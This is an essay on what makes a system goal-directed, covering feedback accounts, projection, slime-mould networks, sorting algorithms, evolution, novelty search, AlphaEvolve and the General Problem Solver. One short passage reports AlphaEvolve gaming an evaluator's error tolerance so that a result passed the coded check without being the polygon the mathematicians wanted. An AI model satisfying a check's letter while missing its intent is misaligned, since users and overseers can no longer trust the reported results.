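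Philosophers who liked the feedback idea tried to state it more carefully. In the version Ernest Nagel defended in 1977, a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised. Goal-directedness has two main signs. A system is *plastic* if it can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points, and *persistent* if it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. The body's control of the water in its blood shows both signs, and so does the torpedo.

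A marble in a bowl does this too. It ends up at the bottom wherever you let go of it, and if you flick it, it rolls back. Hardly anyone thinks the marble is pursuing a goal. One could accept that it is, but Nagel himself admitted that nearly every process would then be goal-directed and the term would be useless.

He therefore added a condition, sometimes called orthogonality, that the variables must be independent, meaning roughly that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others. The marble doesn't meet this condition because the laws of physics tie the force pulling it back to its distance from the bottom, whereas in the blood example no law of nature ties the kidneys' activity to the amount of water a person has drunk.

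In a healthy body, however, the two *are* tied together, since otherwise the kidneys could not correct anything. Nagel dealt with this problem by ignoring any connection that the system itself creates. His example was the governor on a steam engine, a pair of spinning weights that fly outwards as the engine speeds up and so reduce the flow of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any position of the weights, so the connection depends on how the machine is put together.

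Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, replies that this doesn't exclude the marble, because the marble's return also depends on how things are put together. If you smash the bowl, nothing brings the marble back. He tries several other conditions and finds a counterexample to each. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes an ordinary pendulum, but not a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Requiring the forces to be coordinated excludes the pendulum with the magnet, but it also excludes the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water level separately. Requiring complexity doesn't work either. Bedau describes a complicated pendulum that hangs from a balloon on a rubber band, whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it is no more goal-directed than the marble.

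These examples show that complexity is the wrong thing to look for, but they are less convincing against the governor. Disconnecting a governor leaves the weights spinning and the steam flowing and removes only the link between them, whereas smashing the bowl removes the restoring force itself. The governor has one part that registers the error and another that acts on it, but none of Bedau's pendulums has a part that registers how far the bob has swung and adjusts a force to match. Requiring such parts would exclude the marble and keep the torpedo, but checking for them means looking inside the system, which the 1943 method was supposed to avoid.

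The older distinction between active and passive behaviour does not solve the problem either. It excludes the marble, which has no energy source of its own. But it also seems to exclude a clear case of feedback, the float valve in a toilet tank, because the valve only controls water that arrives under outside pressure.

Bedau himself argues that the marble isn't goal-directed because its return to the bottom benefits no one. If an animal used a marble in a bowl as an organ of balance, the marble would roll exactly as before, but it would be part of a goal-directed system because the animal benefits. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, similarly connect goals to what keeps an organism going. Requiring a benefit works well for ends that matter to the system itself, but it seems too strict for regulated ends. If a homing torpedo left over from a war chased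 an empty barge, it might benefit nobody, but it would still correct its course in the same way.

### Too many goals, or none

Even if we set the marble aside, a system's behaviour usually fits many different goals. A torpedo that steers by sound might be aiming at the ship, at the noise of the propellers, or at equal loudness in its left and right microphones. As long as the only noise in the water comes from a ship, all three goals would produce the same behaviour. An experimenter can distinguish some of these goals by towing a noisy decoy, which would do the same job as Wright's lamp. Distinguishing the propeller noise from equal loudness is harder, although the experimenter could feed false signals into the microphones.

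The tests of plasticity and persistence also assign the wrong goal to a system that is working badly, as Bedau points out. In the numerical example, the torpedo settled 12 degrees behind the moving ship from any starting point and after any disturbance, so by these tests its goal would be to lag by 12 degrees. More experiments would point to a different goal. If the ship's direction shifts by 3 degrees a step, the lag is 6 degrees, and if the ship stops, the lag disappears. The simplest explanation is that the torpedo is correcting towards zero lag and can't keep up. But this explanation is about how the torpedo makes its corrections, and we can't get it by watching where the torpedo ends up in a single run.

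There may also be no goal to reach. A cat can wait outside a mousehole after the mouse has left by another way, so no signals from the mouse are guiding it. A defender of the feedback account could reply that the cat would catch the mouse if there were one. That is probably true and would save much of the account, but it doesn't help with impossible goals. For centuries people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and a straightedge. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that it can't be done. Their work could not have succeeded under any circumstances, yet they had a problem, and we can say exactly what would have counted as solving it.

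Okasha thinks that the attempt to define goals by behaviour has probably failed because of difficulties like these. He adds that people often don't show the supposed signs of having a goal. They give up, or change their minds and do something else, and we still regard their actions as goal-directed. He suggests that this is because we think they had the goal in mind.

### Inside the system or in the observer

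He therefore adopts one of two possible solutions and says that a system is goal-directed if it represents a goal. A cat can still represent the mouse after it has gone, and a person can represent a square that nobody will ever construct. This account also gives a principled reason to exclude the marble.

But this account may exclude other things that biologists and engineers have called goal-directed. A simple torpedo could have its two microphones wired so that it turns towards the louder side. It need not represent a ship, or even a state in which the two sides are equally loud. A tadpole develops into a frog quite reliably, but we could probably say that it contains a representation of a frog only if we said that its genes represent one, which Okasha notes is controversial. If the account leaves out too many of the standard cases, he thinks we should conclude that those cases never had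 much in common. For example, knowing how a salmon finds its home stream does not help us explain how a salamander regrows a leg.

The other solution is to say that observers project goals onto nature. On this view, we group the tadpole, the salmon and the torpedo together because they remind us of someone who is trying to do something, or of something that such a person has designed.

Bedau argues against a related idea, that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up. He points out that there are surely living things nobody has discovered, and that they have goals whether or not we find them. And caring where a marble ends up doesn't give it a goal. The projection view can partly avoid the first objection by talking about how we *would* react if we saw the creature. But it can't easily apply to everything, because the reaction is to compare a thing to a person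 who really is aiming at something. If nobody ever had a goal, there would be nothing to compare the tadpole with. The animal behaviour researcher David McFarland nevertheless argued that even our own goals are a delusion that natural selection has given us. Okasha suggests that McFarland reached this view because he did not believe in mental representation at all.

### Triangles that chase and circles that jump

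There is good evidence that people readily see goals. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes like a door. Only one student described it in almost entirely geometric terms. The others described living things, usually people, and often told a story about them. They tended to see the large triangle as a bully.

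Heider and Simmel had arranged the triangle's movements, so the viewers were not wrong to detect some purpose behind them. But they attributed that purpose to the triangle, which wanted nothing, instead of to the filmmakers.

The tendency starts early. In *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age*, György Gergely and colleagues (1995) showed infants a film of a small circle jumping over a block to reach a larger circle, and repeated it until the infants lost interest. Other infants saw the same jump with the block out of the way. The experimenters then removed the block. Sometimes the small circle still jumped, and sometimes it took a straight path, which was new to all the infants.

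Infants generally look longer at what they don't expect. The infants who had seen the block in the way looked longer at the jump than at the straight path, even though the jump was the familiar movement. The other infants looked at both for about the same length of time. So the first group seems to have expected the circle to take the direct route once it could. This need not mean they thought the circle wanted anything. Gergely and his colleague Gergely Csibra later argued that infants this age can connect an action, an outcome and an obstacle without attributing any mental state.

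If a few moving shapes can look like a bully and his victims, then a torpedo or a spider looking purposeful is weak evidence that it has a purpose. But these studies don't show that such impressions are always wrong. People see faces in clouds, and that is no reason to doubt that other people have faces. The students who saw a bully in a triangle presumably recognised real bullies in much the same way.

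We can often check whether we are projecting a goal onto something. The infants predicted what the circle would do when the block was gone, and such a prediction can fail. Dennett's defence of goal attribution relies on the same fact. Heider and Simmel's triangle would fail this check, because if someone put an obstacle on the screen, the triangle would go on moving exactly as before. A homing torpedo knocked off course turns back towards the ship whether or not anyone is watching, so we are not projecting the correction, though we may be projecting when we use the same word for the torpedo, the tadpole and the person trying to square the circle.

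## A slime mould finding the shortest path

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell that can spread over many centimetres. It has no brain or nerves, but it can link two pieces of food by the shorter of two routes. A network of tubes runs through its body, and rhythmic contractions push fluid back and forth along them. The usual explanation of how it finds the shorter route includes no part that detects a path's length, whereas a homing torpedo has a part that detects its target.

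### In the maze

In *Intelligence: Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism*, Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth (2000) cut a maze out of plastic film and laid it on damp jelly. They put pieces of slime mould in the passages, and the pieces grew and merged into one organism that filled the maze. Then they placed a block of food at each end. Over about eight hours, the slime mould withdrew from the dead ends, gathered on the food and kept a thick tube between the two blocks.

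The slime mould was already touching both blocks when the test began, so it didn't have to look for the exit. It only withdrew from most of the maze. In this way it is more like the maze program, which marks squares in every direction before it traces a path, than like the rat.

The passages split and rejoined in two places, which made four possible routes. In one place the branches were about 33 and 41 millimetres long, and the tube always took the shorter one. In the other they were about 44 and 45 millimetres long, and tubes took each about equally often. Nakagaki and colleagues explained that a tube meanders within its passage by more than that difference. *Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths* (2011) slightly overstates the result by describing the organism as retracting to the shortest path in all the experiments. Miyaji, Ohnishi and colleagues also acknowledge in *Failure to the shortest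 path decision of an adaptive transport network* (2008) that the living organism sometimes makes mistakes.

### Around Tokyo

In *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design*, Tero, Takagi and colleagues (2010) gave the slime mould a task with no single right answer. They arranged 36 pieces of food to match the positions of cities around Tokyo, in an arena about 17 centimetres wide, and placed the slime mould at the point representing Tokyo. In about a day it grew over the arena, reached the food and thinned out into a network of tubes.

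The experimenters compared these networks and the real railway with the shortest possible set of direct links between the cities. Across 21 trials, the slime mould's networks were on average 1.75 times as long as this minimum, and the railway was about 1.8 times as long. Travel between cities was equally direct in both. The railway was sturdier, since only 4 per cent of single breaks would cut off part of it, compared with about 20 per cent for the slime mould's networks. The slime mould's figure was 14 per cent when the experimenters shone light on the areas that stood for mountains and water, which it then avoided.

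A good network balances short total length against direct routes and resistance to breaks, and the slime moulds' networks differed in this balance. Any single break would cut the shortest possible network in two. Resembling the railway doesn't show that a network is the best possible either. Tero, Takagi and colleagues say that most transport networks have grown up without a clear overall design.

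### Tubes that thicken with use

*A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding* (Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki, 2007) explains the maze result with two rules. Fluid flows more easily through short, thick tubes than through long, thin ones. Tubes thicken when they carry a lot of fluid and shrink when they carry little.

Suppose two tubes, one of length 1 and the other of length 2, join the same two food sources. Both start with a conductance of 0.5, which measures how easily fluid passes through a given length of tube. The total flow stays at 1, and each tube's share of it is proportional to the tube's conductance divided by its length. That ratio is 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5 for the short tube and 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25 for the long one, so the short tube carries two thirds of the flow and the long tube one third.

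In the simplest version of the model, each tube's conductance changes at a rate equal to its flow minus its present conductance. The short tube's conductance therefore starts to rise at a rate of 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, and the long tube's starts to fall at the same rate. We can approximate this continuous change in coarse steps by setting each conductance equal to its tube's flow and then recalculating the flows.

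| Step | Conductance, short tube | Conductance, long tube | Flow, short tube | Flow, long tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The short tube carries twice as much fluid as the long one at first, then four times, eight times and sixteen times as much. Eventually the long tube disappears. A dead end disappears even faster, because no fluid flows through it.

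This result depends on tubes thickening in proportion to their flow. If they thicken with the square of their flow, the long tube survives instead of the short one when it starts with more than four times the short one's conductance. If they thicken with the square root of their flow, both tubes survive, and the short one ends up carrying four fifths of the flow. Of these three rules, only the proportional one leaves just the short tube from any starting state. *Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths* proves that this rule finds the shortest path in every network with a single shortest path.

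The proportional version is therefore more reliable than the slime mould. Miyaji and colleagues studied mathematically why the organism fails to find the shorter route when two passages join the same two points, a case the proportional version would handle perfectly.

### What a goal adds to the model

The flow model explains what caused the tube to end up where it did without referring to a goal. It includes the length of each stretch of tube, but no part of it adds up the length of a route or compares one route with another.

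As with the maze program, assuming a goal is still useful for making quick predictions about a new maze. But "it wants the shortest path" is not quite the right goal. Predictions based on it fail when two routes are nearly equal in length, and when light falls unevenly on the arena, because the tubes then bend in response to the light. This goal also doesn't predict that the slime mould keeps more tubes when there is less food.

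Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki suggest that the slime mould's shape helps it meet two needs: keeping as much of its body as possible on the food, and keeping its separate parts in contact. When there is little food, only a little of the body can cover it, so more is left over for tubes. These two needs describe the slime mould's aims better than finding the shortest path does. Meeting them also looks like a selected function, since a slime mould that feeds well and stays in one piece presumably leaves more descendants. The slime mould doesn't have to represent either aim, and Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki reproduce the effect of scarce food by letting the thickening of the tubes level off at high flow.

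### The same end by different means

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, thinks a system can be called intelligent even if its mechanism is simple. He argued in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022) that cognition at every scale involves using energy to reach defined outcomes despite new circumstances. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) follow the psychologist William James in defining intelligence as some ability to reach the same goal by different means when circumstances change.

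Levin's best examples come from growing bodies. If an experimenter scrambles the face of a tadpole, the eyes, nostrils and mouth still move to the right places by unusual routes as it turns into a frog. Levin thinks the cells are collectively solving a problem, and he judges this by whether they can still reach the same result when someone blocks their usual route.

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for this ability in something far simpler: sorting algorithms, which are procedures for putting a list of numbers in order. In bubble sort, a program runs through the list and swaps any neighbours in the wrong order. They replaced this central program with a separate rule for each number, under which it changed places with a neighbour when the two were in the wrong order. They then froze some of the numbers, so that these no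 longer moved when the rule required it.

When one number was frozen but its neighbours could still move it, bubble sort finished without errors in all 100 runs. This is unsurprising, because either of two neighbours can start a swap. More surprisingly, lists sometimes became less ordered before they became more ordered. Zhang and colleagues call this delayed gratification, and in bubble sort their measure of it rose from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.37 with three. They find it remarkable because no step in the rules checks whether the list is improving.

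Whether the list goes backwards depends on how we measure order. Zhang and colleagues counted how many neighbouring pairs were in order. In the list 2 4 1 3, two of the three are. Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 2 1 4 3, where only one is, so by this measure the list is further from being sorted. We could instead count every pair of numbers in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. The same swap reduces this count from three to two. Every swap in bubble sort reduces it by exactly one, with or without frozen numbers, so by this measure the list never goes backwards.

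Bubble sort also can't move numbers past one that is completely stuck. It swaps only neighbouring numbers, so the stuck number divides the list into two parts, which it sorts separately. Zhang and colleagues recorded an average of about two errors in this case, because they counted only neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. If the stuck number is in the middle of a list of a hundred, dozens of others may be on the wrong side of it.

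They also found that when they mixed numbers following different sorting rules, numbers with the same rule tended to cluster for a while. Their follow-up suggests this happens because the numbers with the faster rule reach their places first. But they also predict from the clustering that if someone mixed stem cells from different species in one flatworm, the cells should form separate patches, even without any special mechanism for sticking to cells of their own species. If that turned out to be true, it would be a better argument for this way of studying sorting than the backtracking is.

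### Whose competence is it?

Critics of this programme think it credits ordinary mechanisms with abilities they don't have. The philosopher Fred Adams, whose argument Chis-Ciure and Levin describe, accuses its supporters of stretching words like "decision-making". He thinks real cognition requires representations, which stand for things under a particular description and can be wrong. The theoretical biologist James DiFrisco makes a similar complaint in Quanta Magazine (2026), where he says that the psychological concept of "agency" risks attributing a kind of hidden self-awareness to all life. In *Biological agency*, he and Gawne argue that the agency view of organisms is theoretically unsound and has no support in current biology. The science writer Philip Ball replies in *A response to 'Biological agency'* that their target is too broad.

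Chis-Ciure and Levin answer Adams with an example. In some flatworms, a stable electrical pattern determines how many heads the animal will grow if cut. Experimenters can rewrite the pattern, and it need not match the worm's current number of heads. This looks much like a represented goal, because the pattern stands for an outcome that doesn't exist yet and helps to bring it about. Neither the flow model of the slime mould nor the sorting rules contain anything comparable, so the flatworm example may answer Adams without showing that the slime mould has a goal.

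They also concede much of the objection about the observer. They accept that observers define the "problem space" in which a system finds its way, and they treat attributions of cognition as claims about which tools work best for predicting and controlling the system. On that reading, calling a tissue competent is more like recommending a method than discovering a hidden fact about the tissue, and the method is judged by the experiments it leads to.

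To make the claim measurable, they propose comparing the resources a system uses to reach its goal with the resources it would use if it moved at random. The score is the logarithm of the ratio, so a system that uses a thousandth of the resources scores 3. They estimate that even simple organisms do hundreds of times better than chance, but so does a raindrop running down a gutter. Suppose the drop runs a thousand steps straight down. A drop that moved up or down at random would need about a million steps, so if every step uses the same resources, the real drop also scores 3. The score measures how direct a route is, but we can't use it to determine whether the system achieved that directness or, like the raindrop, just followed a slope.

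### Circuits and soap films

If finding a short path is enough to solve a problem, some ordinary physical systems solve problems too. When two wires of equal thickness, one twice as long as the other, each connect the terminals of a battery, the shorter wire carries two thirds of the current. The first row of the table has the same numbers because the equations for flow in the tubes have the same form as those for current in a network of resistors.

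An ordinary circuit stops there, because its wires don't thicken. But engineers can build components called memristors, whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them. In 2011 Yuriy Pershin and Massimiliano Di Ventra showed in simulations that a network of memristors can solve a maze. Nakagaki and Yamada suggest in *Morphogenesis of tube network in true slime mold* that waves in a purely chemical mixture may also be able to find a path through a maze.

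Soap films also find short networks. If you fix pins between two clear plates, dip them in soapy water and lift them out, a film forms between the pins and shrinks until no small change would make it shorter. For four pins at the corners of a rectangle measuring 1 by 1.2, the shortest network is about 2.93 long, but the film can also settle into one about 3.08 long and stay there. Similarly, the slime mould in the model may keep a longer tube that had a head start when thickening grows faster than flow.

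Like a marble in a bowl, the film returns to its shape after a small disturbance. Levin can still rank it low, because it never gets longer before getting shorter. James made the same point about magnets, which press against a piece of wood between them and never go round it. But the maze experiment gives no reason to rank the slime mould any higher. In the simplest model the short tube's share of the flow only rises, and in the maze the slime mould mostly withdraws.

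### The need for food

Unlike a circuit or a film, the slime mould can starve. *Thoughts from the forest floor* points out that organisms without brains face much the same challenges as animals and can benefit just as much from information about their surroundings. If things can go well or badly for something that may feel nothing, food is plausibly an end that matters to the slime mould. A network of memristors is no worse off if it fails to find the way through a maze.

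This is a good reason to say that the slime mould has a problem of its own, but that problem is getting fed. Finding the shortest path is a problem that belongs to the people who built the maze and measured its branches. A slime mould whose tube takes the 45-millimetre branch instead of the 44-millimetre one is probably just as well fed.

A mechanism can serve an organism's need without being problem solving. Human arteries also widen when more blood flows through them, and if one becomes blocked, small vessels nearby can widen into a detour. The patient needs the blood, but hardly anyone would say that the patient has solved a routing problem. Levin would probably reply that the vessels have solved it. He would then have to explain why the memristors haven't solved their maze, or accept that they have. He could say that the detour matters to a living body and the maze doesn't matter to the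 memristors. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes need part of what "solves" means and doesn't help explain how the vessels, or the slime mould, found the path.

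## Evolution and search without an objective

Natural selection presumably produced the slime mould's way of thickening its busiest tubes, just as it produced wings and eyes, which look so much like solutions that people long took them as evidence of a designer. Charles Darwin's explanation relies on only three facts: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Over many generations, traits that help animals reproduce become common, although nothing is aiming at that result.

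In 1994 the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated how long it would take to evolve an eye like a fish's. They started from a flat patch of light-sensitive cells and changed it by 1 per cent at a time, with each change sharpening vision. They needed 1,829 steps, which on cautious assumptions would take fewer than 400,000 generations. In this model, each intermediate eye spreads because it is useful to the animals that have it, not because it will later lead to a lens.

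It is hard to understand how evolution could have had the problem of vision that people say it solved, because nothing goes well or badly for evolution. An animal with poor eyesight does have a problem, since it may starve or fail to notice a predator.

### Bees that "want" to eat eggs

Biologists who accept all this still write as though organisms had aims. Okasha gives the example of worker honeybees, which eat eggs that other workers lay. A biologist may say they do this because they want the hive to raise the queen's offspring instead.

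Whether this is true depends on what the biologist is explaining. If it is why a particular bee eats a particular egg, Okasha thinks the statement is literally false, because a bee's nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid. He thinks similar statements are probably true of some other animals. Scrub jays, for instance, put off hiding food while another bird is watching, and some researchers argue that we can't explain this without beliefs and desires. But if the biologist is explaining why egg-eating evolved, "the bee wants" is a metaphor for the behaviour's selected function.

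Okasha argues against talking only about functions, because a function belongs to a trait, whereas a want belongs to a whole animal. When biologists say what an animal wants, they assume that its traits all contribute to one result, its reproductive success. Okasha calls this unity of purpose. It usually holds, because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing conflict among their genes.

A trait does not always benefit the organism that has it. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a variant of the X chromosome that stops them from producing sperm with a Y chromosome. These males make far fewer sperm, which is bad for the fly, but all of their sperm carry the variant. Similarly, an ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The climbing helps the fluke, which needs to get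 into a sheep to complete its life cycle, so a biologist could not explain it by asking what the ant was trying to achieve.

These exceptions are a good reason to take the practice seriously. If treating an organism as an agent can be a mistake, then doing so makes a claim about the organism and is more than a figure of speech. The biologist could make sense of the ant's climbing by attributing the goal to the fluke. That would still be a metaphor, since the fluke need not have any representation of a sheep.

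### Granny's zinnias

Dennett goes further and defends reading purposes into selection itself. He accepts that selection has no foresight and represents nothing. But hearts spread because they pump blood, not because they make a rhythmic noise, so he thinks we can say there was a reason for them. Similarly, a newly hatched cuckoo has a good reason to push the other eggs out of the nest, since it will then have fewer rivals for food, but it doesn't know that reason. Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating", because no one has to have thought of them. He also accepts that when two accounts of what a trait is for are equally well supported, there may be no fact about which is right.

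In *Against Darwinism*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor objects that selection can't supply reasons of this kind. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at black dots will therefore catch the same meals and leave the same number of offspring. Fodor says that whether there was selection for catching flies or for catching dots depends on what would have happened if most of the dots had been something else, such as pellets. He doesn't think natural selection can settle that.

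A human breeder can select for one trait even when another always comes with it. Fodor imagines a grandmother who grows zinnias to sell at the market. The zinnias that sell best also happen to have the most elaborate roots, but she chooses them for their price, and would choose ones with short roots if those sold better. Her intention determines what she is selecting for. Mother Nature's intentions could do the same, but she is a fiction. Fodor remarks that nobody invents a "Granny Gravity" to explain why objects fall as they do, or admires the objects for having solved the problem of falling.

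When Fodor made a similar argument in a magazine article, a colleague replied on the *Letters* page of the London Review of Books (2007) that causes can take the place of intentions. Even if two traits always occur together, only one of them may cause the advantage. The philosopher Elliott Sober had earlier illustrated this with a child's toy that sorts balls by letting the smaller ones drop through holes. The balls that reach the bottom are all small and green, but they got there because they are small, and they would still fall through if someone painted them red.

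In a 2010 book with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, Fodor argued that there are no general laws about which traits help an organism, because whether a trait helps depends on the rest of the organism and on its surroundings. That is probably true, but the objection still seems to fail, because we know why these small balls ended up at the bottom even though there is no general law that small balls end up at the bottom of things.

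We can also answer the joke about gravity by appealing to causes. Frogs snap partly because earlier frogs got food that way, but a stone's fall doesn't depend on whether falling benefited earlier stones.

Selection is less help in working out what the frog intends. Flies nourish frogs and pellets don't, so there was selection for getting food. Frogs got this food by reacting to small dark moving things. Neither fact shows whether a frog, if it has intentions at all, intends to catch a fly or a dot. Fodor seems right that we can't infer a represented goal from a selected function. Dennett would agree that selection leaves this open, but he doesn't think there has to be a hidden answer. In *Granny versus mother nature*, a reply to an earlier attack by Fodor, he praises Darwin's theory for explaining how meaning can develop by small steps out of things that have none. If it did develop this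 way, we should expect the question to have no exact answer for some animals.

### Breeding a robot to get out of a maze

Engineers have used variation and selection to design things since at least the 1960s. Usually, an evolutionary program scores each candidate by how close it comes to what the engineer wants, then makes altered copies of the best ones. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tried what they call novelty search, which ignores what the engineer wants and scores candidates only on how new their behavior is.

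The experiment used a simulated robot in a two-dimensional maze. Six of its sensors measured the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions, and four more detected which side of the robot the exit was on. A small neural network, a set of simple connected units that turns inputs into outputs, used these readings to steer the robot and drive it forwards or backwards. The evolutionary program searched for a network that could drive the robot to the exit within a fixed time, not for a path through the maze.

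Both mazes had dead ends that led towards the exit. In the medium maze, a robot that wove part of the way along a more difficult passage could get closer to the exit than the dead ends allowed. In the hard maze, a robot first had to go through areas much further from the exit.

In the usual scheme, a robot's score was a constant minus its distance from the exit when time ran out. Novelty search worked as follows:

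1. The program ran each of 250 networks in the maze and recorded where the robot ended up.
2. It compared this position with those of the other current robots and with an archive of earlier ones. The robot's score was the average squared distance to the 15 nearest positions.
3. If the score was high enough, the program added the position to the archive.
4. It bred new networks from the high scorers by combining them and making small random changes, which sometimes added units or connections.
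5. It checked whether any robot had finished within five units of the exit. If none had, it continued.

Lehman and Stanley ran each scheme 40 times in each maze, with up to 250,000 robot trials per run. For comparison, they ran a version that gave every robot a random score.

| What the score rewarded | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
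| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random score) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the closeness score about 56,000. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than scoring the robots at random. (A later passage in the paper gives 4 successes for closeness instead of 3, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

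An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose a dead end stops 10 units short of the exit, while the open route first leads to a point 60 units from it. If the constant is 100, a robot stuck in the dead end scores 90 and a robot that has started along the open route scores 40, so the program breeds mostly from the stuck robot. Most of its offspring behave much like it and get stuck too, and any that begin the detour score worse than those that don't. To beat 90, a robot would have to complete nearly the whole detour on its first attempt.

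Now suppose the program rewards novelty. Once 15 robots have finished about 1 unit from the end of the dead end, the next robot to stop there scores about 1. A robot on the open route that is about 20 units from its 15 nearest neighbours scores about 400. The program breeds from that robot until its part of the maze fills up too, and then the robots that get further along score best.

Something like the dead end may occur in nature. In vertebrate eyes, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which causes a blind spot. An octopus has no blind spot because its fibres run behind the cells. Vertebrates would probably have to go through a stage of worse eyesight to evolve that arrangement, and animals that see worse tend to leave fewer offspring.

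Lehman and Stanley found a similar result outside mazes when they evolved networks to make a simulated two-legged robot walk. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when the score rewarded distance. Many of the runs that rewarded distance got stuck with robots that lunged forward and took fewer than four steps.

### What the experimenters supplied

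Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment does not show that a problem can be solved with no goal anywhere, because they gave the search quite a lot of help.

They defined a robot's behaviour as the place where it finished, because reaching a certain place was what mattered. This choice affected the results. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, robots in quite different parts of the maze could count as the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. The description didn't need to be precise, though. With the maze divided into just 16 squares, the search still found solutions, but it took about three times as long. Recording a robot's position 200 times during each trial, instead of once at the end, made no significant difference.

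The maze's outer walls also helped novelty search. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in 2. A robot could now finish somewhere new by wandering into the empty space in a slightly different direction. In the closed maze, robots that kept finishing in new places had to reach the exit sooner or later. Gomes (2013) describes wasted effort on new but useless behaviour as a general problem with novelty search, and explores methods that reward progress as well as novelty.

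The novelty score didn't depend on the exit, but the robots' compasses pointed to it. A successful network may have used the compass to head for the exit, or it may have evolved a series of turns that happened to suit this maze. We can't tell which from the success counts. An experimenter could find out more by moving the exit and seeing whether the robot changed course.

Finally, the program checked whether it had found a solution. A goal that guides a search affects which candidates the search tries next, whereas a success condition only determines which candidate counts as a solution. The exit was both when the score rewarded closeness to it, but in novelty search it was only a success condition. Without the check for robots near the exit, the program would have bred the same robots up to the point where it found a solution, then kept looking for robots that finished in other places. The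 exit is also only a success condition for the program that marks squares in a maze, as a theorem could be for a program that blindly listed every possible proof.

Novelty guided the search, and in a sense it was a goal, because the program favours high novelty scores. But it was a different goal from getting out of the maze. Someone who knew only that the program favours novelty would expect the robots to spread out across the maze, not to gather at the exit.

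So a search can solve a problem without a goal guiding it towards the solution, and sometimes it does better that way. It is much harder to see how anything could count as a solution without a success condition, because a robot at the exit would then be no different from a robot in any other new place. But the condition can be set after the search has finished. Someone could look through the finished archive for a robot that reaches the top left corner, and find the solution to a problem that nobody had set when the program was running. An engineer who studies a bird's wing to learn about flight uses the results of natural selection in much the same way.

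### A search with a stated objective

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses an objective to guide an evolutionary search for computer programs. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that tests each new program and gives it one or more scores. A language model, a system trained to predict text, proposes changes to earlier programs. AlphaEvolve stores the results and uses the scores to help choose which programs to give the model next.

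One task was to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers using as few multiplications as possible. Each candidate was a program that searched for methods, and the evaluator scored it by how few multiplications its best method needed and how often it found a method that good. AlphaEvolve's best result used 48 multiplications for grids of complex numbers, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied repeatedly.

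In this respect AlphaEvolve was almost the opposite of novelty search in the maze. Its evaluator indicated which direction was better but set no finishing point, and nobody knew in advance whether 48 was possible. To avoid dead ends, DeepMind's researchers designed AlphaEvolve to keep a varied collection of programs and not breed only from the best one.

Even with a stated objective, the search can miss what the user wants. The mathematician Terence Tao and his colleagues later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. In one, they asked for a polygon in which each corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. Their evaluator accepted distances equal to within a tiny error, and AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners in almost the same spot, so that the distances differed by less than that error. The result satisfied the condition in the code but was not the polygon the mathematicians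 wanted.

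## The General Problem Solver and the goals written into it

Like AlphaEvolve, the General Problem Solver (GPS), one of the earliest AI programs, has a stated goal. AlphaEvolve's evaluator scores a program after the language model has proposed it, whereas GPS uses its goal to choose what to do next. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described GPS in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). They wanted one program that could work on many kinds of problem once someone supplied the facts about each kind.

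In means-ends analysis, the solver compares the present state with the goal and picks an action that usually reduces the kind of difference it finds. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. Newell and Simon, who named the method, illustrated it with a man who wants to take his son to nursery school. The boy is some distance from the school, and cars reduce distance. But the car needs a new battery, so getting one becomes a goal. A repair shop has batteries, but the staff don't know that he needs one, so he looks for a telephone.

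UT Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* lists what the program needs. A user specifies a start state, a goal and a set of operators, which are the actions that change one state into another. The program also needs a procedure for finding differences between states and a table that links each kind of difference to operators that may reduce it.

### Three discs

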